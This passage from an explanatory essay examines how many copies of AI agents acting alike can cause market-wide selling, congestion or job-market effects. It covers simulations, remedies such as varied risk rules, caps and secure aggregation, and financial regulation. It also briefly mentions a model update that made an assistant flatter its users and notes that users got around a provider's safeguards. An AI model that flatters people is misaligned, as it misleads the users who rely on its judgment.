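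An audit of deployed systems therefore needs the cooperation of the companies that run them. A financial supervisor or an employment regulator could send every firm the same confidential cases, collect the decisions and calculate the correlation. No firm would have to reveal its instructions or choice of model. The supervisor would still need to know how many customers each system serves, because a high correlation among three small lenders affects few people.

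### Simulated populations

An overseer can use simulation to study conditions that have not occurred yet. Kohli could raise the agents' share of the market from 1% to 15%, an experiment nobody would run on a real market. Ross and colleagues could measure how far the price was from the stock's true value because they had set that value themselves, whereas nobody knows it in a real market.

How far to trust a simulation depends on which parts are real. The traders in the experiment by Ross and colleagues were copies of Claude and Gemini, which a firm could use, so they didn't have to imitate AI traders. The researchers invented the rest of the market, including the random traders and the rule that turns orders into prices. They also included a *market maker*, a dealer who always offers to buy and sell, and kept the gap between its buying and selling prices at 0.5% throughout every shock. Real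 dealers usually widen that gap when prices jump, and some stop trading.

Simulations in which models play people raise the bigger question of whether the models imitate people accurately. Dong and Yakura checked this in their metaphor experiment and found that the simulated writers were less varied than the real ones. A simulation that used such simulated people to study whether AI makes ideas more alike would start with a population that is already too uniform.

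Checks like this one are rare. Ross and colleagues compared their simulated market with one full of random traders, and Anand and colleagues compared their simulated investors with economic theory, but neither group compared its results with a real market containing AI agents. Another study of Freelancer.com did not find the fall in wages that Galdin and Silbert simulated for a job market without cover letters, but this does not show which of their assumptions was wrong.

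A stricter check would be to publish a simulation's prediction before a launch and then measure the result with a two-stage experiment. In the town with 300 vacancies, a simulation with fixed vacancies would predict that 30% of people still find work after everybody gets the assistant. If better applications led employers to create 50 more jobs, 35% would find work, and the researchers would know to correct the assumption that vacancies are fixed.

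### What the records leave out

Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) observes that only AI providers can see directly what people do with their tools. Each provider sees only the use of its own tools. If the three haulage firms had used models from three companies, each company's records would have shown one booking and nothing wrong. Tamkin and colleagues list competitive pressure among the reasons providers don't release usage data, since rivals could learn about their customers from it.

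Providers share even less about business use. Anthropic excluded customers on its business plans and everyone who connects to Claude through their own software from both the results it published in 2024 and the 2026 trial. These groups would include most agents that set prices, screen job applicants or book deliveries. Anthropic runs Clio on some of this traffic for safety investigations but does not publish the results. In the trial, it also withheld or edited descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, affecting up to 4.3% of the conversations in a study. Each study drew a new random sample, so outside researchers could not follow the same users over several months to see whether their opinions shifted.

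An overseer can often count effects where they arrive, without using the providers' records. The warehouse's inbox shows all three bookings, whichever models made them. Bommasani and colleagues used a screening vendor's records to find the applicants whom every employer had rejected, and German petrol prices showed the effect of pricing software without anyone reading the software. Such records are useful only if they cover the whole market. If someone applies to ten employers with ten separate recruitment systems, nobody compares the ten files.

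Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may leave no central records, because people can run them on their own computers without the developer knowing. Neumann and Singh add that open weights let outsiders examine the model but not the software that other companies build around it. However, these models are the easiest to study in correlation audits, because a researcher can run thousands of copies without the developer's permission.

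A provider's records don't cover people who never use its product. Some of the drivers stuck on the road to the cove never asked an assistant for a beach, and curl's maintainers received reports from other people's agents. Crépon and colleagues had the same problem, because they surveyed graduates who were eligible for the programme but had no data on less educated workers who may have lost jobs to them. In the town with 300 vacancies, 200 of the 500 job seekers with the assistant find work, which its provider can learn if they mention it. The 500 without the assistant find 100 jobs instead of 150, and the provider has no conversations with them.

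## Limiting the combined effect

An overseer who can count the cars charging on a street must also keep the fifty-eighth from starting. The electricity company could start each car at a random hour, spread each car's charging over the whole night, or refuse any car beyond the fifty-seventh in a given hour. It could also switch off every charger when the load nears 400 kilowatts, or ask half of the homes to use another company's model. These measures act on the street as a whole, so they don't require any instance to know about the others. Using another company's model would achieve little, however, because any competent model would pick the cheapest hour.

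### Several models, or noise in one

The formula that Ross and colleagues use for correlation shows how much a mixture of models can do. Suppose again that 20% of the variation in choices comes from a model's habits, 10% from circumstances that everyone shares, and the rest from chance and individual context. If a large population divides evenly among $M$ models, only one pair of instances in $M$ shares a model's habits, so the average correlation is

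$$\bar\rho = \frac{0.2}{M}+0.1$$

The effective number of decision-makers is 3.3 with one model, 5 with two, about 7 with five, and 10 with an unlimited number. The number of suppliers is also a poor guide to variety. In the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues, two highly capable models from different companies tended to be more alike than two weak models from the same company.

The effect of randomness depends on where it is introduced. If each of the 200 cars starts at a random hour out of eight, 25 charge at once, give or take five, which is well below the limit of 57. The random hour replaces the choice that the copies shared, but most drivers then miss the cheapest hour.

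Adding random noise to each agent's choice does not remove the part that the agents share. In Kohli's simulation of AI wealth advisers, the agents' views had a correlation of about 0.5. If each agent added its own random noise, twice as large as the typical size of its view, the variance of a single view would rise from 1 to 5 and the correlation would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The effective number would rise from two to ten, but the risk floor, $\rho\sigma^2$, would stay at 0.5 (0.5 × 1 before and 0.1 × 5 after). A correlation audit would show a big improvement even though the population's combined swings were as large as before.

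### Six remedies in a simulated market

Kohli tested both ideas, and four others, on simulated advisers that managed 5% of the market. Each changed version met the same market movements over five years as the unchanged one, with the same clients, so differences in the results come from the remedy. The table shows how each remedy changed the size of the market-wide falls that the agents caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods:

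| Change to the agents | Change in the worst falls | Clients' yearly return, adjusted for risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | 0% (±5) | +0.03 |
| Views that depend more on each client's circumstances | +6% (±3) | +0.41 |
| Noise in views, at the largest dose | +12% (±4) | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 |
| Risk rules that vary between agents | −52% (±6) | −0.02 |
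| A cap on the agents' total trading | −35% (±4) | 0.00 |
| Varied rules, slower trades and the cap together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 |

Noise cost clients money because it made the agents trade more. With the most noise, they replaced their whole portfolios about 11 times a year instead of once, and each trade moved the price against the client. Smaller amounts left the worst falls about the same but still cost clients 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year. Slower trading reduced costs because the market had time to absorb the orders.

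When Kohli repeated the three-part combination under 14 other sets of assumptions, it cut the worst falls by 59% to 70%. Its effect on clients ranged from a loss of 1 percentage point a year to a gain of 2.7, and none of these figures differed reliably from zero. So the combination seems to cost clients nothing measurable, but the gain in the table is not reliable. In the replay of the 2020 crash, with agents managing 10% of the market, the combination reduced the extra fall they caused from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, with a wide margin of error.

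### Why the rules mattered more than the models

The earlier example of three rounds of selling shows how varied rules help. A headline lowered the price by 3 dollars, and each dollar it fell pushed 100 agents past their loss limits, so the loop gain was 0.5 and the total fall was 6 dollars. If every client still had a limit but the limits were further apart, perhaps only 40 agents would reach theirs for each dollar. The gain would then be 0.2 and the total fall 3.75 dollars. Varied limits help less in a very large fall, which eventually reaches every client's limit.

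Changing the models leaves those limits where they are and alters only the agents' views, which mostly move money from one share to another.

More surprisingly, making the views more independent slightly worsened the market-wide falls. Kohli's explanation depends on the assumption that the price moves with the square root of the unabsorbed orders. Selling 4 units of a share that nobody else is trading lowers its price by 2. If 9 units of selling are already waiting, selling 4 more adds only about 0.6 to the fall, taking it from 3 to 3.6. Agents with similar views crowd into some shares and out of others, and the resulting imbalances reduce the price falls when the risk rules make everyone sell. This benefit of crowding largely disappeared when Kohli made prices move in proportion to orders, so it may not exist in real markets.

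Kohli also compared two kinds of risk rule. Some agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes volatile, and others do so when the client has lost too much. A simplified calculation had suggested that slower trading would help most with the volatility rule, but the full simulation gave the opposite result:

| Rule that all agents follow | Effect of varying the rule | Effect of trading over five days |
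|---|---|---|
| Sell when volatility is high | −65% (±20) | −19% (±14) |
| Sell after a large loss | −8% (±12) | −34% (±17) |

Every agent sees the same volatility, which comes mainly from the news, not from the agents' own trades. Selling more slowly therefore can't change that signal, but agents with different targets respond to it differently. Under the loss rule, an agent sells half of its holdings at once. Its clients already reach their limits at different times because they hold different amounts of shares, so varying the limits further adds little.

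Using several models is still a good defence against one model's mistake. In Kohli's simulation, a company whose agents received a false view of the news did less damage if it served fewer clients. Using several models also limits the harm from an update that makes one model flatter its users, or from a screening model that is biased against certain applicants. Using several suppliers doesn't help if every company's agents receive the false view, but the three-part combination roughly halved the resulting fall, from 1.22% to 0.64%.

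Kohli recommends model diversity to reduce crowding in single shares too, but the evidence for this is weak. Using ten equal providers reduced the sharpest swings between shares by 1% among ordinary agents and by 5% among agents with strong views.

### Caps and stops

A cap limits the total and lets activity within that limit continue. At the warehouse, a reply saying that ten o'clock is full would be enough to enforce one. Somebody has to decide who gets the places, and if they go to whoever asks first, the fastest agents will get them. A cap also needs a sensible limit, and there is none for reports of real flaws in curl. Finally, it needs a running total, which does not exist for a slight shift in opinion.

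In the version of Kohli's cap shown in the table, once the agents' combined orders pass 20% of a normal day's trading, they may together trade only 10%. This cap took effect on about 15% of days. A stricter version, which took effect at 10% and allowed 5%, cut the worst falls by 59% but restricted trading on more than half of all days. When Kohli combined the ordinary cap with varied rules and slower trades, it took effect on fewer than 1% of days.

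Halting all trading is a cruder measure. US stock exchanges do this when the market falls 7% in a day, and Kohli includes such a halt in the simulation. But in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents caused falls of between about 0.6% and 2.2%, so the halt would usually come too late to prevent them. A halt also stops people who have a good reason to trade, and investors who expect one may rush to sell before it.

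In the fund from Anand and colleagues' study, a cap on withdrawals can prevent a run without ever taking effect. With 50 investors and a return of 1.2, an investor who stays gets more than the 1 available today unless at least twenty others leave. If the fund allows only ten withdrawals, anyone who stays gets at least 1.125, so nobody has a reason to run and the ten withdrawals may go unused. But if the return is 0.9, ten investors get out with 1 each, while the other forty cannot leave and get 0.84 each.

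In a speech on 16 November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that even legitimate AI agents acting for customers could speed up bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

### A total that no firm has to reveal

Applying Kohli's cap requires knowing the combined orders of all firms' agents, but no firm can share its clients' trades. The solution uses *secure aggregation*, which adds up the participants' numbers while keeping each one secret.

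Suppose three firms' agents want to trade −40, +10 and −50 million dollars, where a minus sign means selling. Each pair of firms agrees on a secret random number. One firm in the pair adds it to its figure, and the other subtracts it:

| Firm | True order | Secret numbers | What the firm sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | +700, +250 | 910 |
| B | +10 | −700, +90 | −600 |
| C | −50 | −250, −90 | −390 |
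| Total | −80 | 0 | −80 |

The supervisor receives three figures that are meaningless individually, but they add up to the right total because the secret numbers cancel. Real systems use much larger secret numbers, so a firm's message reveals practically nothing about its orders.

The total could still reveal one client's trades to somebody who knew everyone else's. In Kohli's design, each firm therefore limits how much any client can contribute to the total, and the supervisor sees it only with random noise added. This gives clients differential privacy.

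The same sums show how alike the agents are. Each firm rescales every client's trades so that their typical size is 1. If $S$ is the daily sum over $N$ clients, then

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N^2}{\text{average of }S^2}$$

If a million clients trade independently, the sum is typically about 1,000 in either direction. If they amount to two effective decision-makers, it is typically about 700,000. Noise large enough to hide one client is tiny compared with that. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the estimate of the effective number of decision-makers was typically off by 0.2%.

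The cap is more sensitive to noise than the estimate, because it has to react to each day's total. With a million clients or more, the cap worked as well as one based on the exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest setting, noise triggered the cap on about 23 extra days in every 100, and the cap reduced the worst falls by 24% instead of 41%.

Under the scheme, no instance needs to know anything about the others, and each firm has to report only its own orders. But secrecy also protects a firm that reports a false figure, since nobody sees that figure on its own. A supervisor would need to check some reports against the transaction records it already collects.

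### Updates in stages

A developer can release a new version of a model to a small share of users, watch what happens, and go back to the old version if necessary. With 500 million weekly users, releasing the GPT-4o update to 1% of them first would have reached 5 million people. That alone would not have been enough, since the users who tried the update before its release liked it. A staged release helps only if somebody measures the right thing during each stage, and longer stages also delay good updates.

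Releasing an update in small stages can miss population-level effects. Suppose an update makes the car-charging model better at finding the cheapest hour. If 10% of the 200 homes get it, 20 cars charge together and draw 140 kilowatts. At 25% they draw 350 kilowatts with no visible problem, but at 50% they draw 700 and the power fails. The French experiment with job advisers suggests varying the share of users who get an update from place to place. A developer that gave the update to every home on one street would discover the problem on the first night, after one power cut.

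Going back to an older model does not undo the effects of the newer one. Someone who resigned on bad advice does not get their job back, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Restoring the old version everywhere at once also changes how all copies behave at the same time. If the new version had made a million agents sell a share, the old one might make them all buy it back on the same morning, so a developer may need to go back in stages too.

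### Who can act, and who gains

A developer can change how every copy of its own model behaves but can't control a rival's copies. A platform, such as a broker or a booking site, handles actions from any model. A broker could give its clients different risk rules, spread out their trades and cap the total it handles. Only a regulator could do these things across firms or order the firms to take part in an encrypted sum.

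The simulation applied each remedy to all the agents, but a firm has little reason to adopt one alone. If a single broker spread its clients' sales over five days during a crash while its rivals sold at once, its clients might sell at the lower prices its rivals had caused. Kohli argues that supervisors should treat the settings of the agents' risk rules as a matter of financial stability.

Variety among models has the same problem. Ross and colleagues note that each company has an incentive to use the most capable model available, even if a more varied population would serve everybody better. They suggest that companies may need a way to coordinate, and they list possible ways to produce variety, such as training models to behave differently, disturbing their inputs, or requiring companies to disclose which models they use. Kohli's result with noise is a reason for caution about disturbing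 inputs, at least when the noise is added to a shared view.

The hiring example with two firms and one outstanding candidate shows what coordination might involve. If both firms use the algorithm, each gets 35. If one goes back to its recruiter, that firm gets 32.5 and the other gets 52.5. So the firm that keeps the algorithm could pay the other any amount between 2.5 and 17.5 to do so, and both would be better off. With hundreds of firms, each would prefer that somebody else pay, and competition authorities might object to rivals making deals about how they hire.

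In an appendix, Ross and colleagues sketch how better AI models could make medical billing worse. Hospitals use AI to word their bills so that insurers pay more, and insurers use AI to find grounds for paying less. If the hospitals' models all exploit the same ambiguity in the billing rules, claims rise together. The insurers' models learn from those claims to refuse more of them. Each hospital and each insurer gains from a better model, while bills, refusals and paperwork all grow. Ross and colleagues present this as an application of their framework and did not test it.

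### What regulators ask for

In finance, *systemic risk* usually refers to the collapse of a whole financial system. The European Union's AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm to society from general-purpose AI. The Act's definition, quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that have a significant impact because of the models' reach or their foreseeable harmful effects on, for example, public health, safety or society as a whole.

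This definition fits some population-level effects better than others. A flattering update that reaches 500 million people a week plausibly falls under it, since the definition includes reach. The synchronised selling in Kohli's simulation is a poor fit, because simple risk rules caused it and would work the same way with a weak model or none. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 papers and found that systemic risks from AI rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually, which is also hard to reconcile with a definition tied to one model's capabilities.

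A recital, the part of an EU law that explains its purpose, comes closer. It says that these risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Its list of concerns includes "the effects of interaction and tool use" and the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity. But its example of interaction is a model that controls physical systems or interferes with critical infrastructure, which a single instance could do. Neither the definition nor the recital calls for testing how large numbers of copies behave together.

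In finance, the main international guidance is *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) from the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its publications are not binding. The June draft offers twelve practices as a "menu" for individual institutions. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the final version came out on 15 October and also has twelve, four on company-wide governance and eight on managing AI from its introduction to its retirement.

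The FSB's final version strengthens the advice on agents. It drops the draft's suggestion that firms could treat them as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), firms should define when an agent must ask a person for approval, depending on the risk of each use, and should test and monitor each application in proportion to its importance and risk.

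These tests cover one firm's applications, and a firm could pass them all while its agents sold at the same time as other firms' agents. The approval rule has the same limit. The draft's example, reported by TechCentral (2026), is to require human approval for transactions above a certain size. In the example with three rounds of selling, every agent sold one share worth about 100 dollars. No sensible threshold would catch a sale of that size, yet the sales that the risk rules triggered lowered the price by about 3%.

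Of the practices in the June draft, the one that comes closest to addressing the whole population of agents tells firms to manage the risks of relying on outside suppliers, including concentration risk. That would help with one supplier's mistake, but Kohli's results suggest that concentration is a poor guide to market-wide selling. In 240 simulated markets with widely varying conditions, Kohli tried to forecast the agents' worst falls from earlier data. The concentration of model providers had no predictive value, while an index built from the agents' total trades, public prices and an estimate of how strongly trades move prices explained 56% of the variation. A supervisor could calculate this index from the encrypted sums but would have to refit it to real trading data, because Kohli tested it only in markets that the same model had generated.
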